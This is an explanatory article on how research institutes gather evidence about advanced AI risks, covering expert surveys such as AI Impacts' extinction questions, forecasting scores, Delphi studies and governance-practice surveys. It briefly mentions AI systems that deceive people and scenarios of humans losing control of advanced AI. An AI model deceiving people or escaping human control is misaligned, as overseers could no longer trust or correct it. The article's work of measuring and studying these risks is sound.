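# How research institutes gather evidence on advanced AI risks and governance before decisions are made

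## Why evidence is needed before the outcome is known

Research on the risks and governance of advanced AI deals largely with events that have not happened yet. Advanced AI here means general-purpose systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out increasingly long tasks with little supervision. Governments have to decide how to regulate these systems, and companies whether to release them, before anyone can observe many of the disputed harms and benefits. Several research institutes try to supply evidence in advance by asking experts for probabilities, holding forecasting contests, measuring in controlled trials what people can do with AI's help, studying how societies handled earlier technologies, and rehearsing crises.

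### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective or harmful measure, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm.

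They attribute the dilemma to two problems. First, researchers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and its pre-release test results are a poor guide to how it behaves in use. Second, developers know things about their training data and internal tests that they do not share with outsiders. Disclosure rules could ease the second problem but would do little about the first, because developers cannot reliably make these predictions either.

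Several companies faced the dilemma in 2025. They tested whether new models could help a novice develop biological weapons and could not rule it out, so they released the models with extra safeguards. No attack had shown that the danger was real. If it was not, the safeguards prevented no harm and presumably hindered some legitimate biologists.

The speed of AI progress makes all this worse. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI agents (systems that plan and act on their own) could finish, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human professional half an hour. The length of the tasks agents could finish this reliably had been doubling about every seven months. Five months later, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gave the doubling time as four to seven months. Suppose a law takes two years to draft,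 pass and bring into force. If the doubling time is seven months, agents would progress from half-hour tasks to tasks of about five and a half hours in that period. If it is four months, they would reach tasks of 32 hours, or four working days. Both doubling times are within the panel's range, so legislators could be writing for systems with quite different abilities.

The UN panel, a body of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025, also describes an evidence dilemma: by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. Its definition leaves out the danger of acting too early. The panel's document and the safety report are not independent, because Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. Researchers disagree about how much evidence a government should require before it acts, and a definition that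 mentions only the danger of acting too late tends to favour requiring less.

### A synthesis that may not recommend

The International AI Safety Report began at a summit of governments at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced the commission. As host, the UK asked Bengio to chair the work and required the writers to summarise the best existing research instead of producing new material, and to make no policy or regulatory recommendations.

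The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), written for the first report, then set out more detailed rules. They drew on the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Writers must state where experts agree, where they disagree and why, and what the limits of the evidence are. They may cite work that has not been peer reviewed, because the field moves too fast to wait for review. The chair makes the final decision on content, but advisory panel members who still object may have their view noted in a footnote or appendix. Governments nominate the panel members but cannot veto any of the text.

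The first full report came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 experts contributing. The team also published an interim update in October 2025. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the chair, quotes the team's explanation that the field was "advancing far too fast for a single annual report".

A synthesis can only be as good as the studies it draws on, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these are uneven. They find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but have to rely on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory for risks that may come with future capabilities. To fill part of that gap, the 2026 edition included forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

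### Three questions a decision-maker asks

Suppose a minister learns that experts put the chance of some AI-related disaster at 20%. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out how little follows: the figure does not show whether any particular action would change it. (Language models drafted most of their text, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.) It helps to keep three questions apart:

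- How likely is the harm?
- What would a given measure change?
- What will society look like in the long run?

A simple sum connects the likelihood of a harm with the effect of a measure. Let p be the probability of the harm, L the loss if it happens, r the fraction of the risk that a measure removes, and C the cost of the measure. On expected value alone, the measure is worth taking if

p × r × L > C

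Suppose p is 10% over the next ten years, L is $1,000 billion and C is $12 billion. A measure that removes 30% of the risk saves $30 billion in expectation and is well worth the cost, but one that removes 10% saves only $10 billion, less than it costs. If the harm turned out to be twice as likely but the measure removed only 5% of the risk, the expected saving would still be $10 billion. A government that researches only p could therefore choose badly, because the choice also depends on how much of the risk the measure removes.

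Suppose, using the same numbers, that the measure is equally likely to remove 30% of the risk or none of it, and that a free one-year trial would show which. Acting at once is worth $3 billion on average (30/2 − 12). If the risk is spread evenly over the ten years, waiting a year gives up a tenth of the benefit but saves the $12 billion if the trial shows that the measure doesn't work. Waiting is then worth $7.5 billion on average ((27 − 12)/2), so the government should wait. If the whole risk is instead spread over the next two years, waiting gives up half the benefit and is worth only $1.5 billion ((15 − 12)/2), so the government should act now. The evidence dilemma therefore has no general solution, because the right choice depends on when the harm would come, which is among the hardest things to know about a fast-moving technology.

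Each question requires different evidence. Decision-makers can judge the likelihood of a harm from surveys, forecasts, the record of similar events, and experiments that show whether a necessary step towards the harm is possible. To judge the effect of a measure, they need trials of the measure itself, cases where someone tried something like it, or conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an event if a certain policy is in place. Evidence on the effects of measures is the scarcest. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research into whether public education, backup systems for infrastructure and other such measures help society withstand AI-related shocks.

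This calculation can't be done for the long run, because nobody can put a figure on L when the question is who will hold power or what people will do all day, so researchers mostly write scenarios. The OECD has four for AI in 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Its analysts consider all four plausible and pair each with a precedent. For example, the speed of passenger aircraft rose steadily from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off, while DNA sequencing sped up for two decades as new methods replaced old ones.

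Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use forecasts in much the same way. They note that defence planners plan for a war without waiting for agreement on its odds. This is sound advice for choosing which contingencies to plan for, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each plan, which requires a rough probability. Studies also cannot settle which choice is right for everyone. Sarma and colleagues observe that a security official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast and still reasonably choose differently, because they weigh risks and benefits differently.

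### Kinds of evidence, and who gathers them

Recorded judgment is the cheapest kind of evidence and covers the widest range of questions. Researchers question people who are likely to know and record their answers in a survey (everyone answers once), a Delphi study (experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise) or a forecast that someone can later check. AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, has surveyed thousands of AI researchers about the future of their field. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at the University of Oxford, studies how governments and companies could manage AI and has surveyed specialists in that subject. MIT FutureTech, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies what drives progress in computing and the risks that come with it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, runs forecasting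 tournaments and studies how to improve people's probability estimates.

Respondents can give a judgment on any question, including those they know very little about, and they can be wrong even about things they observe directly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of experienced programmers who believed that AI was speeding them up on complex tasks when it was slowing them down by 19%. Only a controlled experiment could have shown that. In a randomized controlled trial, chance decides who gets the AI system, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the system. Active Site, a non-profit, runs such trials on whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests how long a task AI agents can complete on their own. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines leading models for dangerous abilities and helps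 to run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

Experiments are limited because each covers one set of tasks and one group of people, and the models tested may be out of date when the results appear. Nobody can ethically run a trial of a catastrophe, so researchers draw inferences from past cases or from simulations in which officials play out a crisis. RAND, a large American non-profit that does policy research for governments, uses both. Epoch AI, a research group, draws inferences from trends. It collects data on the computing power, cost and performance of AI systems and studies how long the trends can continue. Cases include factors that trials leave out, such as rivalry between states and officials' lack of sleep, but the lessons can depend on which cases researchers choose.

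Most of these bodies are outside the AI companies. That matters to Sarma and colleagues, who want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. But institutes also have interests of their own. Sarma and colleagues, for example, work at RAND, which is among the organisations whose testing work they want funders to expand.

### How to read a probability

A probability forecast assigns an event a number between 0 and 100%. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, that alone does not make the forecast wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. A long list of events given a 10% chance, half of which happened, would count against the forecaster.

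Anyone keeping such a list first needs rules for deciding whether a predicted event has happened, which forecasters call resolution criteria. The prediction "AI will be good at mathematics by 2030" has none. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave even odds that AI models would reach 75% accuracy by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). That prediction has much clearer criteria, though a careful question-writer would also specify how many attempts a model gets and who runs the test. Sarma and colleagues attribute much of the apparent disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive to different definitions, but they add that a good deal remains when people use the same definitions and data.

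The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose Ann forecasts 10%, Ben forecasts 60%, and the event happens:

- Ann scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81
- Ben scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

Had it not happened, Ann would have scored 0.01 and Ben 0.36. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

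Ben looks far better here, but one event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. If the true chance was 10%, then over many such events Ann's score would average 0.09 and Ben's 0.34. The problem is worse for rare events. If a disaster has a true yearly chance of 1%, and two forecasters say 1% and 3%, the higher forecast triples the case for action in a policy calculation like the one above. Yet their expected Brier scores differ by only 0.0004, which is too small to distinguish from noise with any realistic number of questions.

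Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster who has said "20%" of fifty different events is well calibrated at that level if about ten of them happened. But someone who knows that it rains on a fifth of days can say "20%" every morning and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing wet days from dry ones. The Brier score also rewards making that distinction. For advanced AI, Sarma and colleagues find that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check even calibration.

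The rain figure is a base rate, meaning how often something happens in a class of similar cases. Forecasters commonly start from a base rate and then adjust for what is different about the current case. If a power grid has had two major failures in 40 years, the starting point for next year is 5%. There is no such count for AI catastrophes, and the absence of a disaster so far is limited evidence that the risk is low. With a true risk of 5% a year, ten years without a disaster would still occur about 60% of the time. Forecasters have to use another class of cases (new technologies, industrial accidents, wars, extinctions of species), and their choice can change the estimate substantially.

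Studies that question many people have to reduce the answers to one number. Suppose five experts give the probability of a catastrophe as 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 60%. The median, or middle answer, is 2%, while the mean, their sum divided by five, is 14.6%. Answers about AI risk are often skewed like this, with most people giving low numbers and a few giving very high ones that raise the mean. If the most worried expert moved from 60% to 90%, the mean would rise to 20.6% and the median would stay at 2%. The median describes the typical respondent, but the mean is the better guide for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the most worried expert is right is itself a considerable risk. A headline that gives either figure without the spread hides how widely the experts disagree.

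## Surveys of AI researchers and governance specialists

Many headlines about what AI experts believe come from one series, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts keeps the questions almost unchanged from round to round, so the results show how opinion changes. Smaller surveys came earlier. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom questioned several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and the typical respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by some date between 2040 and 2050.

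### Who answers

For the 2023 survey round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) tried to reach everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading conferences and one leading journal. They found 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about AI's dangers. AI Impacts offered $50 to one pilot group and nothing to another, and the paid group responded so much more often that AI Impacts extended the payment to everyone. The 2022 round went to a random half of the authors at two of the conferences and drew 738 responses.

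AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, when the answers were 21 months old. If the length of tasks that AI agents can finish doubles every seven months, it would have doubled three times in that period. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

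### How answers become a date

Each respondent who gets a question about timing supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them, chosen at random, say how many years it will take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half say how likely the event is within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three points. The curve starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and its height in any year is that person's probability that the event has happened by then. Next they average the curves. If Fᵢ(t) is the height of person i's curve in year t, the group's curve is

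F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the date that reaches the newspapers is the year in which F(t) passes 50%.

The date at which the group's average curve reaches 50% can hide wide disagreement. If three people put the probability of the event happening by 2047 at 95%, 50% and 5%, their average is 50% and the group's date is 2047. People who answer "never" also affect the average, because Grace and colleagues enter "never" as 100 million years. If a fifth of respondents answered that way, the group's curve could not rise above about 80% on any timescale that matters. Other ways of fitting and combining the curves are also defensible. Tom Adamczewski has reworked the 2023 analysis and released code that lets anyone try the alternatives, as *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes.

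### Two questions, 69 years apart

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. One question concerns high-level machine intelligence, the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerns full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both, AI Impacts tells respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases like jury service where being human is itself a qualification.

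An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Respondents put it decades later in every round. These are the years in which the group's curve reaches 50%:

| Round | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
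| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for a 10% chance in the 2023 survey are closer together, at 2027 for tasks and 2037 for occupations, but still in the wrong order. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap between answers to the question about tasks and the question about occupations. They point out that only the question about tasks tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Only the question about occupations follows a warm-up, in which respondents estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon's working day may make people more cautious than thinking about "tasks" in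 the abstract. If the two questions describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by how a question is worded.

Forecasts similarly depend on whether respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, or given years and asked for probabilities. In the 2023 survey, answers in years implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, while answers in probabilities implied the same chance by 2057, 17 years later. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues give them equal weight and combine them to get the well-known 2047 forecast.

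A government would plan differently for 2040 than for 2116, and the survey gives it no basis for choosing between them. Changes between rounds are more useful because the wording of each question stays the same. From 2022 to 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier, and both moved earlier again in 2024. Since the answers to two such different questions shifted in the same direction twice, researchers have probably changed their minds. The longer record is less consistent. Between 2016 and 2022, the date for tasks barely moved while the date for occupations moved later, and respondents in the later rounds put 15 of 18 narrower milestones from the 2016 round further off.

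Since each round reaches a different set of people, some of the change in answers between rounds could reflect who took part. Grace and colleagues checked this when they expanded their survey from two venues to six in 2023, and found that authors from the new venues gave similar answers to the rest. A more direct method is to question the same people again. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did this in 2019 with people who had answered in 2016, and reported the results in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a standing panel of experts in the same way.

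### The extinction question

The most quoted result concerns the end of humanity. Each respondent in 2023 got one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the answers:

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
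| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%.

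The answers in the table are not quite coherent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the group asked the narrower question gave higher numbers. The means differ by 3.2 points, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The mention of losing control probably brought to mind a vivid scenario that some of those who were asked the general question did not think of.

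Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10% and the mean rose two points to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump when only a few answers change. In 2023, 47% of those asked the general question had already answered 10% or more. Only a few more had to do so for the median to reach 10%, which is why the mean rose so little.

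Other surveys show how much the answers depend on how the question is asked. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%. In a 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. In a survey that let more than 4,000 AI researchers name their main worry in their own words, only 3% named existential risk. These results are consistent with each other, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5%, consider it plausible, and still worry mostly about disinformation.

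### Objections and replies

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his view that many of them reflect the outlook of people who already fear extinction, and that some require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist. He is right that the question on long-run outcomes requires this assumption. But the three extinction questions had higher mean answers without requiring it, so the assumption did not produce the alarming figures.

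Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the AI Impacts survey and regretted it because the questions don't specify how extinction would come about. This criticism is hard to answer, since one respondent may picture an engineered pandemic and another a slow loss of political control, yet the survey averages their numbers as if they were about the same thing. In the *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts concedes that it can't tell how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and it has some evidence that the share is low. It also replies that respondents aren't asked only about catastrophe, since half of them answered questions about everyday harms such as misinformation before any about extinction.

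The low response rate is another concern. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, but only 15% of those contacted took part, so the respondents who gave that answer were about 9% of everyone contacted. Grace and colleagues correctly point out that large surveys often have response rates no higher than this, but a sample can be biased even when its response rate is typical.

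AI Impacts has stronger replies. About 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it, so few can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. The group also found a median of 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. These people have no obvious reason to join a survey to spread alarm, so their answers are good evidence that activists did not produce the overall median, which was also 5%. The mean is less reliable, because respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave a higher median, 9%, and would raise the mean if they were overrepresented.

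Sceptics may also decline to take part, as Dietterich did. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Twelve used it, and two of them mentioned concerns about the effects of such research. If a tenth of non-respondents in 2023 stayed away because they consider the risk negligible, and the rest resemble those who answered, the share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance would fall from 58% to about 53%, and the median would not change. Sceptics would have to be considerably more numerous than that to overturn the result.

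Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers in industry, women, highly cited authors and people in Asia were less likely to answer. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence sooner and gave extinction a median probability of 10%, so fuller participation from Asia would probably have made the results more worrying. The choice of venues excludes some people altogether. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts does not invite authors from the main conferences on AI ethics. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers now publish less.

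Critics have also noted that AI Impacts gets money from funders who worry about AI catastrophe, including Open Philanthropy. The group answers that funding for this work is easy to find, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that it uses much of the money to pay respondents in order to reduce bias. It publishes its invitations, questions and anonymised data, which is a better safeguard than either side's claims about its motives.

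Dietterich's most serious objection is that respondents do not carry out a risk analysis and need not justify their numbers. Grace and colleagues largely agree. They say their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting, and they cite the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the estimates. The most extreme framing effect appeared in a Forecasting Research Institute study of college graduates. Some of them first saw examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the extinction risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in percentages.

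AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents are so easily swayed. It argues that someone who means one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that people who have thought longer about the issue give similar or higher figures. Both arguments have some merit, but AI researchers' answers have also shown large framing effects. Giving the lightning example to a random half of respondents in the next round would be an easy way to test whether it changes their answers.

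AI Impacts also defends the survey on more modest grounds. People often used to say that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. None of the objections above undermines that finding. But using 5% or 10% as the probability p in a cost-benefit calculation requires much more trust in the respondents' judgment than the survey can justify.

### How the choice of people changes the answer

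In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, the same as the median AI researchers gave for a similar period in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

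The two groups were just as far apart on timing. The median attendee saw a 50% chance that by 2033 AI could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. AI Impacts' respondents had put the automation of all occupations at 2098. The easier 90% threshold and the 14 months between the surveys explain some of this 65-year gap, but surely not all of it.

This is selection bias, which arises when the people in a study differ systematically from those it is meant to describe. Few people devote their careers to preventing a disaster they consider very unlikely, so a meeting of those who did will produce high estimates whatever the true risk is. The organisers acknowledged this. The figure is still evidence of what leading people in the field believe, and they may have studied the question more closely than anyone else. But a survey cannot show how much their estimates reflect greater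 knowledge and how much they reflect the worry that drew them to the field.

An audience at Harvard University, surveyed in an experiment on public events, was even more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* used a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and the median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. The question added a word or two and offered ranges instead of asking for a number, but the median was probably higher mainly because people who think AI may end the world are more likely to attend an event about it. Nearly the same question has produced medians of about 5%, 25% and 50% among different groups.

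Interviews need the same caution. In 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published conversations with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that the producers found interviewees through their own contacts and acknowledge that safety staff are over-represented.

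Sarma and colleagues note that selection may also skew surveys of AI researchers toward optimism, because people who are optimistic about the field's potential are more likely to enter it. Selection affects every group, so readers need to know how a survey found its respondents before comparing its results with those of other surveys.

### Support for governance practices

Surveys can also ask what companies and governments should do. The best-known example is *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), which the Centre for the Governance of AI produced when companies had few settled practices for handling dangerous models. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual work. The researchers invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and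 51 replied. They rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do.

On average, respondents agreed with all 50 practices. For several practices, 98% of respondents (all but one) agreed at least somewhat. These included assessing risks before releasing a model, testing it for dangerous abilities, letting outsiders audit it, restricting how customers may use it, and red teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

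Agreement on this scale shows legislators which rules few specialists would oppose, and makes it awkward for a company to dismiss outside audits as a fringe demand. It is not evidence that audits work, because someone who strongly agrees that companies should commission audits has not estimated r, the fraction of the risk that audits remove, or C, their cost. They may think that audits prevent half of all disasters, or that audits prevent almost none but are cheap and harmless.

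Respondents can also agree on a word but mean different things by it. An audit might mean anything from an afternoon of typing questions into a chatbot to a month of full access to a model and its training records. If 51 experts agree but have read the same papers and attended the same workshops, their answers are not 51 independent pieces of evidence. Even direct experience can mislead, as it did the programmers who wrongly believed that AI was speeding them up.

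Respondents agree almost unanimously on lists of sensible precautions, which don't require them to give anything up, but they divide when a question involves a trade-off. In AI Impacts' 2024 round, Portfolio reports, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety. But when asked what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Even a perfectly random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, so the poll does not establish that support for slowing down has grown.

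The summit survey let attendees name up to three fields that should get significantly more resources. Technical safety research ranked tenth of 14, behind policy work and advocacy, with 15% selecting it. Attendees may still have thought it important, since the question was about where additional resources should go. Attendees also favoured more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, but some had read memos arguing for that priority before they answered.

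A survey could get closer to estimating r by asking experts how likely a harm is with and without a given measure. The Delphi study of 272 experts described in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* included such estimates, but they too rest on judgment rather than trials of the measures.

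## Delphi studies and quantitative risk models

Delphi studies, unlike ordinary surveys, give experts a chance to reconsider their answers. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer published an early account of the method in 1963. Researchers use it mainly where data are scarce, so AI risk is an obvious subject for it.

### How a Delphi study works

1. The organisers recruit a panel of experts and define each question.
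2. Every panellist answers alone, with a rating or a probability and usually a written reason.
3. The organisers remove the names and send everyone the spread of answers and the reasons.
4. Panellists keep or revise their answers. The organisers repeat the cycle for a set number of rounds, or until the answers stop changing.

Anonymity prevents some common problems of committees, where people defer to a senior colleague, go along with the majority, or defend a position because they have already taken it in public. Two experts may also disagree only because one of them misread a definition, and reading each other's written reasons can reveal the mistake.

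Experts in a Delphi study can reach agreement without learning anything. They can't see who gave which answer, but they can see where the majority is. Suppose five experts give the probability of some event as 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%. The organisers show them the median, 10%, and each expert moves halfway towards it to conform, without hearing any new arguments. The answers are now 6%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved, and the mean has fallen from 15.4% to 12.7%.

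Drop-out can have a similar effect if panellists who disagree with the majority lose interest and leave. Organisers can test for conformity by hiding the group's answers from a random part of the panel. They can also check whether panellists who changed their answers mention an argument that persuaded them. Disagreement that lasts through several rounds is often more informative than agreement, because by then the panellists have read the case against their own view.

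### What 272 experts expected from 24 risks

MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 people from 37 countries, nearly all with at least two years' professional experience of AI risk, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. Between rounds, panellists received the anonymous comments and charts of the ratings.

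The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Panellists estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each of these risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a civilisational scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

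Panellists did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, with no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These are the figures for the five risks with the highest expected severity:

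| Risk | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means races between developers or states that lead them to release unsafe systems. The other two risks that stayed above 10% with mitigations were environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%).

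The intervals show how much each mean might change with a different draw of similar experts, not how far wrong the experts might be. They overlap so much that the order within the table means little. All five risks have an average severity between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale. When every panellist could pick three top concerns from the whole list, no risk got more than 27% of them.

### Who is exposed and who should act

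The panel also rated seven groups from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and the wider public had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, but the public's median responsibility rating was 2 or 3. Developers of general-purpose AI had the highest responsibility ratings, together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The panel rated companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Among 14 sectors of the economy, it considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

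Saeri and colleagues conclude that the people best placed to reduce the risks have too little incentive to do it. They acknowledge that in other industries, too, the people who are harmed differ from those responsible for preventing harm. Passengers suffer when an aircraft fails, for example, while engineers and regulators are responsible for preventing it. But aviation makes up for this with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability, which have few equivalents in AI.

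The responsibility ratings are partly moral judgments, so more data would not settle the disagreements. One panellist thought users should bear more responsibility than developers, arguing that if knife manufacturers had to answer for stabbings, they would sell only blunt knives. Each rating also combines who can act, who should act, and who causes the harm, and a regulator could score very differently on each.

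The panel agreed most at the extremes. Of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" (5), 81% met the study's standard for consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable" (3). Part of the difference arises because the standard requires a majority of panellists to choose the median rating. A median of 5 requires about half of them to choose 5, but a median of 3 can occur when hardly anyone chooses 3.

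### How far to trust the percentages

The word "catastrophic" covers outcomes of very different sizes in this study. If a government values a life at $5 million, a million deaths equal $5 trillion, which is 50 times the study's $100 billion financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a pilot because some of the risks already do more damage than that. A small increase in cybercrime could still reach the higher threshold. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. If it costs $300 billion a year, a 7% increase due to AI would add about $100 billion in losses over five years. A panellist who added up losses in this way could reasonably give a high probability without expecting anyone to die.

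The answer format may also have raised the figures. Someone with no opinion who spreads 100 points evenly over five levels gives catastrophe 20%, close to the highest mean in the study. Few panellists will have done exactly that, but people are often reluctant to give any level zero. The results for AI welfare, the risk that AI systems themselves might suffer, suggest that the format had this effect. Saeri and colleagues left those ratings out of their charts because the severity scale included no harms to AI systems and panellists said they found the question hard to interpret. Yet even this risk had a mean probability of catastrophe of at least 5%. A future study could test the effect by giving half of the panel a scale with more levels below "catastrophic".

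All the published probabilities are means, which a few very high answers can raise. Saeri and colleagues report that panellists differed sharply over how many points to assign to catastrophe, so the typical panellist probably gave a lower figure than the mean.

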